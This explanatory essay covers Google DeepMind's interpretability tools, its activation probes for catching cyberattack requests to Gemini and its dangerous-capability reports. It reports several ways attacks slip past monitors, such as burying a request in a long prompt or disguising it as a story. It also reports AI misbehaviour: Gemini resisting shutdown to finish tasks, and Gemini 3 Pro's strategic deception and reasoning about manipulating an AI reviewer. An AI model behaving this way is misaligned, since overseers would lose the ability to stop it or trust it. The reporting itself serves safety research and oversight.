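Each score then has to pass its own threshold θ, which the SAE learns in training. The JumpReLU function leaves a score unchanged if it is above the threshold and sets it to zero if it is not:

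fᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ > θᵢ, and fᵢ = 0 otherwise

For example, if three scores are 0.3, 2.1 and −0.4 and their thresholds are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.2, the results are 0, 2.1 and 0. Nearly all of the 16,384 scores become zero, and the few that remain are the active features. A decoder uses them to rebuild the original vector:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so the reconstruction x̂ is a weighted sum of the active features' directions, plus a constant. Training adjusts the weights and thresholds to make this loss as small as possible:

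L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, and the second is the number of active features multiplied by λ, the penalty for each one. If an SAE can use 60 features with an error of 5.0 or 100 features with an error of 4.5, the loss is lower with 100 features when λ is 0.01 (5.5 against 5.6) but lower with 60 when λ is 0.02 (6.2 against 6.5). Researchers usually train several SAEs with different values of λ, since no one knows which is best.

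SAE training doesn't specify what the features should mean. Researchers look at the text that activates a feature most strongly and guess its meaning, or ask another language model to guess. A feature may not match any concept the model uses, so Lieberum and colleagues prefer to call the learned directions "latents".

### Why outsiders could not easily train a full set

The encoder and decoder of one such SAE each have 2,304 × 16,384 weights, or about 75 million in total. A university group could train one SAE of this size, but the team trained SAEs at three sites in each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers: the output of the attention step, the output of the next processing step (the MLP), and the running total that passes to the next layer. One SAE for each of the 78 sites comes to about 5.9 billion weights, more than twice as many as the model has, though this is approximate because the attention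 vectors may have a slightly different width. The widest SAEs, with about a million features, have 4.8 billion weights each.

Training them also takes a great deal of data. Lieberum and colleagues stored the activations on disk because regenerating them for every run would have been less efficient. For Gemma 2 9B, the activations from 8 billion tokens at a single site took up about 100 tebibytes. The team could process a batch of 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds when training an SAE with 131,000 features on eight of Google's AI chips. At that speed, training one SAE takes about a day, and training one for each of the model's 126 sites, at a single width and value of λ, would keep the same eight chips busy for over four months.

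The full release contained more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting the versions with different numbers of active features. The team used over 20% as much computing power as OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Earlier work on modern models had mostly covered a single layer, but researchers need every layer to trace how a model reaches an answer. Some of that work also used private models that outsiders could not study.

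*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended this full coverage to all five sizes of Gemma 3 and added more transcoders. An SAE describes the model's activity at one point, whereas a transcoder imitates the MLP's calculation between two points, which makes it easier to follow how one feature leads to another. Crosscoders look for features spread over several layers. Cross-layer transcoders imitate the MLPs of all layers together. They take a lot of compute because each feature can contribute to every later layer, so a 26-layer model needs 351 sets of decoder weights instead of 26. The team trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models.

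| | Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma Scope 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Every layer | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B |
| Selected layers | Gemma 2 27B | Crosscoders on four layers of each model |
| Main tools | SAEs, plus one set of transcoders | SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders, plus cross-layer transcoders for 270M and 1B |
| Versions for chat models | Three layers of the 9B model | Every tool |
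| Parameters | Hundreds of billions | Over 1 trillion |
| Stored activations | About 20 pebibytes | About 110 petabytes |
| Licence | CC-BY-4.0 | CC-BY-4.0 |

The last two size figures for Gemma Scope 2 come from Endigest's automated summary of the company's announcement. McDougall and colleagues do not give a total number of SAEs, but their list works out to about 4,500, not counting the extra ones on selected layers. The five models have 188 layers between them, and each layer has SAEs at three sites, in two widths and two sparsity levels, with a second copy for the chat models. The same method gives about 3,000 single-layer transcoders. The CC-BY-4.0 licence lets anyone use, change and share the tools, even commercially, if they give credit.

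The technical paper is dated 16 September 2025, but Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the interactive demo on the website Neuronpedia, dates the release to December. The paper cites work from October 2025, so it was still being edited after the date on its cover, and the tools may not have been ready. The gap therefore doesn't show that approval took three months.

Outsiders have used the releases, though it is hard to tell how widely. McDougall and colleagues say the quality of open research built on the first Gemma Scope encouraged them to make another. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) seems to use Gemma Scope 2 to study how fine-tuning changes a model, one of the open problems the team had suggested. Some of the other research on SAEs in Gemma, including work by members of the team, has been about how badly SAEs perform.

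### The team's results against its own method

No one has a list of the concepts a model uses, so researchers cannot check an SAE's features directly. They can measure how well an SAE reconstructs activations, but that does not show whether its features are useful. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore tested SAEs on the practical task of detecting whether a user intended harm, even when the user had added a jailbreak.

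The researchers compared the SAEs with a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the activation vector by a learned weight and adds up the results. They expected the probe to do well on familiar kinds of prompt because it learns from labelled examples. They thought the SAEs might do better on unfamiliar ones, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful features should have less opportunity than a probe to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

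The researchers trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with new jailbreaks. The test set also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the main words in a dangerous instruction. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt ranks above a random harmless one, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for random guessing. On layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones.

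The SAEs did worse. No single feature could classify even the training prompts well. A combination of about 20 features worked almost perfectly on familiar prompts but noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had expected. Further training on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

This was partly because the SAEs had discarded useful information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts, or 0.039 lower with the chat-trained SAE. If these figures are also AUROC, the larger drop was from about 0.999 to about 0.95, so the probe would misrank nearly 500 of every 10,000 pairs of prompts instead of about ten.

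SAEs did help the researchers check their data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts actually detected question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed this and other accidental differences before training the linear probe, so the probe benefited from the SAEs' one success. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025), a conference paper whose co-authors included Rajamanoharan and Nanda of the DeepMind team, reported similar results with simpler methods and found no consistent advantage for SAEs in classification.

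One reader objected that the test was unfair because people had defined "harmful intent" and labelled the examples, and a probe is the ideal tool for finding a concept that people have already defined. The model might use a slightly different concept, which an SAE could find correctly and still score badly. This is a good objection to the claim that SAEs find nothing real, but a less persuasive defence of their usefulness, because a company monitoring for misuse needs to detect the concept that people care about. Smith and colleagues said it was hard to know how far one task should change anyone's mind, and they gave more weight to the series of poor results from several groups.

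Later evidence has mostly supported them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading types explained about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the features. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

### The move to pragmatic interpretability

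After these results, the team moved most of its effort away from SAEs. Shah and Farquhar describe its new approach as pragmatic. The team now picks an important problem, such as detecting misuse or explaining strange behaviour, and uses a measurable task to track its progress. It uses whichever method works, including simply reading what a model writes. Smith and colleagues had started with the more ambitious hope that SAE features might approximate the concepts a model really uses.

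Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 after its interpretability team had given fundamental SAE research a lower priority, which *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* acknowledges. The release still made sense because SAEs can suggest explanations that nobody had thought to look for, and other researchers could use them without paying to train them. McDougall and colleagues say they are interested in using SAEs to debug odd behaviour, but less excited about inventing new types of SAE.

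The team deserves credit for publishing evidence against a method it had worked on for years and had encouraged others to use. It also suggested that the field was putting too much effort into SAEs. If it had not published, some outside researchers would have spent months on the same disappointing experiments. The reviewers evidently did not require the team to protect the reputation of Gemma Scope, which Google had released less than a year earlier.

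Like the team's other accounts of its disappointments, though, this is only weak evidence of how reviewers treat findings that could hurt the company, because Google does not sell SAEs. The result was even useful to the business, since it suggested that probes would be a cheap way to monitor Gemini. Anthropic had also invested heavily in SAEs, so the bad news was not only about Google's work. The team's reports of Gemini cheating and attempting blackmail in tests are better evidence that it can publish embarrassing results.

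Although this study used an open model, some of the unfamiliar prompts came from an internal chat dataset, so outsiders could not repeat the test exactly. Similarly, Lieberum and colleagues had checked some of their SAEs with prompts used to train an early version of Gemini. Outsiders can still train their own probe on Gemma, use the released SAEs and see whether they get a similar gap, which they cannot do with Gemini.

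### Probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) is the team's most detailed account of a safety method for Google's main product. The team wanted to detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. A second language model can check every request, but it may double the cost of running the service. A probe adds almost no cost because it uses activations that Gemini has already produced.

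Long prompts were the main difficulty. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, so an attacker can put a short harmful request among several large programs. A basic probe scores every token and averages the scores. If 50 harmful tokens score 10 each and the rest score 0, the average is 5 in a prompt of 100 tokens but only 0.0005 in a prompt of a million. The basic linear probe missed 99% of the long attacks in the team's test.

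Taking the highest score instead of the average solves that problem but causes more false alarms on long prompts. If each token in a harmless prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring high enough to set off the alarm, a 100-token prompt will almost never do so, but a million-token prompt will about 63% of the time. One probe that used the highest score raised false alarms on 82% of long harmless prompts. The researchers' preferred design takes a weighted average over each run of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest of these averages, so one odd token has less effect but a short harmful passage still stands out.

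They trained this probe only on short prompts and a few multi-turn conversations, 3,175 examples in all. Training an older type of probe on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much. In the table below, "rewritten attacks" are requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised as part of a story. The overall error is a weighted average in which a false alarm on everyday traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare and false alarms annoy ordinary users.

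| Classifier | Overall error | False alarms, long harmless prompts | Missed long attacks | Missed multi-turn attacks | Missed rewritten attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 0.7% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 20.65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 0.2% | 13.42% | 20.85% | 33.87% |
| Preferred probe | 2.64% | 1.23% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.71% | 0.2% | 55.41% | 27.41% | 41.76% |
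| Basic linear probe | 6.18% | 0.5% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 47.56% |

The preferred probe performed almost as well as the two larger Gemini models, Flash and Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues describe it in one place as better than language models, but by their main measure it was slightly worse than Flash and Pro. It did better than both only under a weighting they had used earlier in the project, which gave less importance to missed attacks. The best results came from having the probe decide the clear cases and pass about 8% of prompts to Flash. This combination had a lower error than either alone, though the margins of uncertainty overlapped.

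The probe missed 42% of the rewritten attacks, and the researchers say their methods do little to stop people who adapt to the defence. The published paper includes this figure, although a cautious reviewer could have objected that publishing it would make a Google safeguard look weak and show attackers that disguising a request as a story often works.

The researchers omitted the material that would help attackers most. They used an AI system to improve a prompt for generating disguised attacks, which raised its success rate from 20% to 26%, but they did not release the improved prompt. They also used an unreleased version of Gemini without safety training. They say their findings informed the probes now running in Gemini, but they don't say which design Google chose or what score triggers action. They disclose that their own probe reads the layer halfway through the model, but not the number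 of layers or the length of the activation vectors.

The researchers repeated part of the study on Gemma 2 9B, using public datasets about ethics, truthfulness and news, so that outsiders would have something to check. The older attention probe did about as well as the new designs in this test because the training and test prompts were of the same kind. The result supports the general method but does not test the main claim, which is about long prompts. To test that claim, other companies have to try the design on their own models.

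Google probably did not hold the paper for six months before releasing it. The researchers credit a Gemini 3 model with suggesting the central idea of their method for deciding which prompts to pass on. Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, and the paper came out in January 2026. The researchers also discuss another paper from January 2026, so they were still working on theirs that month and probably finished it shortly before release. This evidence is indirect, since it comes from a footnote and a citation, but it suggests that reviewers either did not consider the paper strategic or exempted it from the embargo.

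The paper's acknowledgements thank Anca Dragan and two others for unspecified "publication help". This could have been ordinary editing, but Dragan is the manager Shah takes disputes to, so it may also have meant getting the paper approved. Most of the team's work on mitigations remains unpublished, so this paper is not typical.

### Self-preservation or unclear instructions?

The team has also used what it calls model forensics, investigating suspicious behaviour to find out whether a model had a bad motive. In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research reported that several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down. Some people took this as a sign of a survival drive. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a more ordinary explanation, that the models' instructions were ambiguous.

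The researchers gave Gemini a series of maths problems, which it had to fetch one at a time by running a command. After the third, a message warned that running the command again would shut the machine down, so Gemini could not both obey and finish its task. The researchers counted Gemini as compliant only if it ran the command immediately, and they changed the instructions to see what effect this had.

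| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no mention of shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown warning may appear, and you must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| Same priority, but you will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |

They ran each version 1,000 times. In many of the other 93% of runs, Gemini tried to submit its answers early or save its work, as a sensible employee might, rather than sabotage the shutdown. When it failed to comply despite the warning, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or not losing its progress. It also complied every time when the shutdown came after it had submitted its answers. The clearest instructions worked in all 500 runs of OpenAI's o3 and all 500 runs of o4-mini.

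A run of 1,000 successes is consistent with a failure rate as high as about 0.3%, and the researchers said resistance might return in a different setting. Palisade's own clearer prompts had reduced resistance but not eliminated it. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* later reported more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, and some of the models still sometimes subverted the shutdown to complete a task.

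A commenter argued that the study had missed the point. Safety researchers have long worried that an AI system will resist shutdown because it would prevent the system from achieving its goal, whatever that goal is. Gemini seemed to be reasoning this way, and a stronger instruction merely overrode it. Someone replied that protecting a particular task was enough to explain the results, without a general tendency towards self-preservation. That seems right about these experiments. But a system that disables its off switch to finish some maths is dangerous even if it has no wish to survive, and the researchers accepted that unclear instructions could lead to serious accidents.

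The study would have been easy for Google to approve. An outside group had made Gemini look bad, and Google's researchers found a less alarming explanation. They also reported the same favourable result for two OpenAI models, so nobody could call the work hostile. These advantages to Google don't make the finding wrong. The study also involved no secrets about Gemini's design, because the researchers only changed prompts and read the model's reasoning. Outsiders could repeat most of it through Google's paid service.

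### Does interpretability pass review more easily?

Nobody at Google appears to have explained publicly how reviewers treat interpretability papers. Nanda's public remarks about approval concern how large organisations settle disagreements, not how reviewers treat interpretability. Any answer therefore has to be inferred from what the company has released.

Interpretability research on Gemma is probably easy to publish because it has little commercial value. Google had already published the models' weights, and anyone with enough computing power could have produced similar SAEs from them. The tools also give researchers a reason to choose Gemma over a competitor's open model. Still, the first release needed internal negotiation. Lieberum and colleagues credit Nanda with coordinating the "various stakeholders" whose cooperation the launch required, and they thank several people for help with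 the connection to Gemma.

Gemini is different from Gemma because SAEs could reveal how Google built it. An SAE's decoder has one row for each number in the activation vector, so anyone who downloaded an SAE for Gemini could see the model's width. A full set would also show the number of layers. For a simple language model, these two figures give a rough estimate of the parameter count, about 12 × layers × width². With 50 layers and a width of 8,000, that would be about 38 billion parameters. The formula works less well for Gemini 2.5, which uses only part of its network for each token, but the width and number of layers would still be useful to a competitor. The SAEs' features might also give hints about the training data. Google appears never to have released an SAE for Gemini, and these risks would be a good enough reason not to.

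The probes paper is evidence against the idea that interpretability has no commercial value. A monitor that costs a ten-thousandth as much as a language model could save a company a lot of money, and competitors can now copy the design. Reviewers may have accepted that risk because Anthropic had already published research on cheap probes for the same purpose, so Google had less to gain from secrecy. They may also have thought that publishing would make other companies' models safer, or that leaving out some details protected Gemini well enough.

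So reviewers probably care more about which model a paper describes, and in how much detail, than about whether it is interpretability research. If so, the Gemma releases are not evidence that safety research is exempt, since a capability paper based only on public weights should pass review just as easily. The probes paper is better evidence of an exemption, because it concerned Gemini, described a commercially useful method, and apparently came out without a six-month delay. But it is only one paper, and it had help from a senior manager.

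## Dangerous-capability tests and the reports that accompany Gemini models

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could seriously help someone with harmful acts such as launching cyberattacks or building weapons. Google DeepMind first described its tests of Gemini in a research paper, but it now publishes most results in company reports that accompany new models. Outsiders can judge the timing of these reports more easily than the timing of papers, because they know when each model became available. It is less clear who edits the reports, or whether they go through the same publication review as papers.

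In March 2024, Mary Phuong, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the early paper *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. They tested Gemini 1.0 on persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation (whether a model could copy itself and obtain money or computing power) and self-reasoning (whether it could understand and change the software it was running in). In one experiment, a chatbot tried to persuade people to give part of a £20 bonus to charity. The researchers found some early warning signs but no strong dangerous capabilities, which was a comfortable result for a company to publish. The paper gave other developers enough detail to build similar tests.

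### How a test becomes a published result

The process starts with a threat model, an account of how someone could use the AI model to cause severe harm. For cyberattacks, staff studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). They divided each attack into seven phases and asked one or two experts what each phase had cost and how much of it AI could automate. Suppose an attack cost $1 million, including $400,000 for writing software. A model that could do half of that work would cut the total by $200,000, or 20%. The report does not include the experts' figures.

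Evaluators then turn the threat model into tasks. In a March 2025 paper, Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and built 50 challenges around the skills attackers need most. These skills include gathering information about a target, writing and using hacking tools, and staying hidden. Twelve of the challenges are hard enough to challenge an experienced professional. The model works on a test computer, where it can run commands and search the web. It succeeds if it obtains a hidden piece of text called a flag.

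Google gave Gemini 3 Pro 75 attempts at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. This is a sensible way to look for danger, since an attacker can also keep trying, but it makes scores depend on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts has a 78% chance of solving a challenge in 75 attempts and an 18% chance in 10. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 100 attempts but fewer tools, and Google warned that the scores of different models were not strictly comparable.

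Staff then compare the results with a Critical Capability Level (CCL), the level at which a model without safeguards could create a heightened risk of severe harm. A model that reaches the alert threshold, which is set somewhat lower, may soon reach the CCL. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, up from six for the Gemini 2.5 models, and passed the alert threshold. Two of the 11 solutions used unintended shortcuts, but experts counted them after reading the transcripts and deciding that the model could probably have solved those challenges properly. Google does not give the threshold as a number, but it was probably no higher than six, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had also reached it.

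Google based its conclusion that Gemini 3 Pro was still below the CCL on a newer set of 13 challenges, which simulate whole attacks with several stages. The model completed none of them. If the 13 are a fair sample of such attacks, a score of zero is consistent with the model being able to complete about one in five. A model that gets through three stages out of four also scores the same as one that fails immediately. Google called these results preliminary and hoped to publish more about the challenges later. So the most important number in the cyber assessment came from a test that outsiders could not examine. Shah had told Wiblin that a test can be ready to inform a launch long before it is ready for a paper, and this seems to be an example.

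Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum decides whether to release a model, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). Staff also prepare a public version of the assessment. Google does not release the internal version, so outsiders cannot compare the two.

For the manipulation test, Google recruited 610 participants in Britain through the research website Prolific. Of these, 421 talked to a Gemini model instructed to win them over to a particular position and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with ordinary arguments. The researchers measured whether participants changed their opinion and whether they were willing to sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

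They reported the effect as an odds ratio. If 30 of 100 people donate after talking to the model and 20 of 100 after reading flashcards, the odds are 30/70 and 20/80, and the ratio is about 1.7. Both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro beat the flashcards on most measures, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two models. In separate simulated conversations, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor, even when its only instruction was to help someone reach a decision. Google published this unflattering result but gave no frequencies in the text, so readers cannot tell whether the rate went from 1% to 2% or from 10% to 40%.

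### What four versions of the framework promised to disclose

Google has revised the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) three times. Most of the changes concern which risks it covers and how staff assess them, and few concern what Google will tell the public.

| Version | Main changes | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | CCLs for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research | Google would explore policies for alerting outside bodies |
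| 2.0, February 2025 | Deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its aims; recommended security levels | Google "aims" to tell governments about certain serious risks |
| 3.0, September 2025 | Harmful manipulation; more weight on expected real-world harm | No new promise of public reports |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Lower "tracked" levels for some risks; stronger security; a description of governance | Same conditional promise to governments |

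Google presented its 2024 *Frontier Safety Framework* as a first attempt and later used it to assess Gemini 2.0, according to its announcement of version 2 (Google DeepMind, 2025). AGORA, a database of AI policies, summarises that version's treatment of misuse and deceptive alignment in its entry *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) presented version 3 as covering more risks and refining the assessment process. Google updated their post when it published version 3.1 in April 2026. An outside summary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, identifies two main changes: the tracked levels, which apply before a risk becomes severe, and stronger security against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

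Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a narrow disclosure clause. If a model reaches a CCL "that poses an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google aims to share relevant information with governments, subject to confidentiality and its commercial interests. Under the rest of the framework, Google should not release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, so the clause would mostly matter for a model still inside the company or one whose safeguards failed after launch. Google does not promise the public anything in the clause, but it has done better than its written policy by publishing FSF reports.

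Version 3 also changed what a reported result means. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that reasons for longer, had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Google could not at first rule out that the model had reached the CCL, but decided after further analysis that it had not. Under the revised method, the newer Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold. Google said the new method was better calibrated to real-world harm. It continued to apply CBRN safeguards as a precaution.

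The explanation may well be right, because a model can know a lot of biology without making an attack more likely, for instance if it only repeats what is on the web. But Google hasn't published numbers for the old or new thresholds, so outsiders can't tell whether it made the test more accurate or merely easier to pass. Google could settle this by publishing the results for both models under both methods.

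Version 3.1 also lets Google consider what rivals already offer when it decides whether a dangerous model is safe enough to release. If another public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google's model probably adds little risk. Outsiders could check that argument only if Google published a comparison of its own safeguards and its rivals'. According to the Financial Times' source, reviewers had blocked a paper that compared Gemini unfavourably with other models.

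### The missing model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro free for anyone to use on 25 March 2025 and published nothing about its safety tests, according to *Open Letter Background Information*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. On 2 April, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before release and that safety information was "forthcoming". The next day, Gemini's head of product told TechCrunch that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card because the release was experimental. Google had still not published one a week later.

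Google published a six-page model card about three weeks after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fortune reported that an AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome". In the May version, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google wrote that it would publish a detailed technical report once per family of models, after the 2.5 series became generally available. It published the longer report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), in late June, three months after the public first used the model. Under this policy, the label Google chose for a release determined when people would learn about its risks.

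Calling the model "experimental" is a poor reason for the delay. A criminal can do as much with a free experimental model as with a finished one, though the label might justify a short card for a version that only a few hundred testers use. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the first model to reach Google's own alert threshold for cyberattacks, although Google may have recorded that result on a later version than the March release.

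In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Google had signed the commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, days after publishing the first version of its framework. Signatories agreed to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks, and to explain how outsiders such as governments took part in testing. The lawmakers objected to the delay, to the card's lack of substantive detail about outside tests, and to Google's refusal to confirm whether the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model.

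Google replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was keeping its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. It added that the UK institute and other outside testers check its models, including Gemini 2.5. This answered the question about the institute five months after the release.

Whether Google broke the commitment depends partly on whether one goes by its purpose or its exact wording. The lawmakers had the better case on purpose, because people need a risk assessment while they are deciding whether to rely on a model, and Google did not claim that publishing one in March would have been dangerous or revealed secrets. But the text set no deadline and allowed companies to withhold information that would increase risk or reveal too much of commercial value, so a report in June was arguably enough to satisfy the wording.

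They asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name its outside testers and the dates of their tests. Google has since done part of this. It published the Gemini 3 Pro report with that model's launch in November 2025. Its February 2026 progress report named the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among those that had early access to Gemini 3 or assessed it. Version 3.1 of the framework defines an external deployment as a release to anyone outside Google, which would cover an experimental model. But Google uses that definition to decide when it must test a model, not when it must publish the results.

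### Comparing the Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 reports

The Gemini 3 Pro report is 25 pages long and contains far more information than the six-page card for its predecessor, but its level of detail varies greatly by subject.

| Subject | Results with numbers | Described only in words, or missing |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Scores on three outside multiple-choice tests | Open-ended questions, expert attempts to get dangerous help, laboratory trial |
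| Cyberattacks | 11 of 12 hard challenges; 0 of 13 simulated attacks | Alert threshold, design of the 13 attacks, outside tests |
| Manipulation | Effects on 610 participants | Alert threshold, frequency of manipulative techniques |
| AI research | Scores on five engineering tasks | Alert threshold, outside sabotage tests |
| Misalignment | 3 of 11 tests of situational awareness; 1 of 4 tests of stealth | Rate of deception in outside tests |

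Google gave the fewest figures on CBRN weapons. Experts asked Gemini 3 Pro for help with detailed scenarios and compared its answers with what they could find on the web. They found that the model mainly saved time and that its answers lacked the detail an attacker with limited resources would need. Its answers about nuclear weapons were generally accurate and usable but contained little new information. An outside tester rated its potential for radiological and nuclear misuse as "moderate" on a scale from minimal to catastrophic. Google also considered early results from a randomised trial in which novices did laboratory work with help from AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, but did not report what the trial found.

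Information hazards are a good reason to withhold the scenarios, the questions and the model's answers, and Shah has said that much of this material is hazardous. But they don't explain why Google omitted totals. A statement such as "experts judged 12 of 300 answers useful to an attacker" would be safe to publish. Google hasn't given its reason, but it may have thought that expert judgements were too complicated to reduce to a count, or that a count would make a bad headline.

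Anthropic disclosed more about its CBRN testing than Google DeepMind did. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* rated the detail of CBRN reporting as high for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and moderate for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic had described more than ten evaluations over 16 pages, including a trial that tested whether the model helped people plan how to acquire a bioweapon. The Gemini 3 Pro report, published after this comparison, has only about three pages on CBRN weapons.

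Google was surprisingly open about misalignment. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. Google's experts accepted that this could affect users in rare situations, but thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was poor at hiding its actions and understanding its own situation. The published extracts from the model's private reasoning include one about whether it could manipulate an AI reviewer, and another containing the sentence "My trust in reality is fading" and a drawing of a table being flipped over.

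If the communications department could remove anything embarrassing, it would surely have removed that. Google also disclosed some facts about training, including that it rewards Gemini for keeping its reasoning short. But it compared Gemini 3 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers learn that the model sometimes deceives people but can't tell whether it does so more often than Claude or ChatGPT. The report is therefore good evidence that Google will publish faults in Gemini, but it provides no evidence that Google will publish an unfavourable comparison in an official document. The interpretability team's comparisons with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 appeared in informal forum posts.

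Google also ran the full CBRN and misalignment tests on a similar earlier version rather than the exact model it released. It concluded from general capability tests and a few extra CBRN checks that the final version was not materially different. This is a reasonable way to avoid delaying a launch, but a change in training can make a model more deceptive without making it more capable, and capability tests would miss that.

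Google did not publish a full report for every model after Gemini 3 Pro. It released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, but in July Google DeepMind's frontier safety page listed only the Gemini 3 Pro report. According to the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card, as quoted by the policy tracker ConductAtlas, the new model was better at cyberattacks and had reached the same alert threshold, though not the CCL.

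Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is much longer, at over 90 pages. It has about 12 pages on CBRN weapons, seven on cyberattacks and 15 on manipulation. It also has separate sections on how well Google's safeguards cover dangerous requests and how well they resist jailbreaks, for both cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google wrote that people inside and outside the company kept testing its safeguards, but gave no success rates. A longer report does not necessarily include more numbers, and companies have good reason to withhold examples from jailbreak tests.

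The largest addition is at least 30 pages on loss of control, including an assessment of the model's alignment. Google examines whether Gemini is speeding up AI research and whether the company could lose control of models it uses internally. It found no significant overall acceleration, although AI was automating some parts of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports Google's figure that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google had instead relied on a published set of engineering tasks. Data on its own engineers' productivity is commercially sensitive, so publishing it is a real increase in openness, though a reassuring finding is also easier to approve.

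The timing was also better than in 2025. Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced the model on 30 September as "rolling out soon", and Kavukcuoglu announced its general release on 13 October. Two hours later, Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) introduced the company's safety and security work. Dragan had also helped to build the product.

Google launched Gemini 4 Carbon 15 days after Argon's general release. In *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) called it Google's strongest model, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity capabilities. Under version 3.1 of the framework, Google must repeat its full assessment for a new version of a model only if it has improved enough to undermine the earlier case for its safety. Argon's cyber results would be weak evidence about a model that Google advertises as stronger in that area, so readers would lose much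 more from a short card with only a conclusion than they did with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### What the law now requires

Until recently, Google could choose whether to publish any of this. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework for their most advanced models and follow it. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also publish a transparency report by the day they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarise the company's assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of outside evaluators. Catastrophic risks are roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

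If SB 53 had applied in March 2025, Google would probably have had to publish a report on the day it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. It might have invoked an exception for models that a company shares mainly so that others can help develop or evaluate them, but that argument would have been weak for a model that anyone could use for free.

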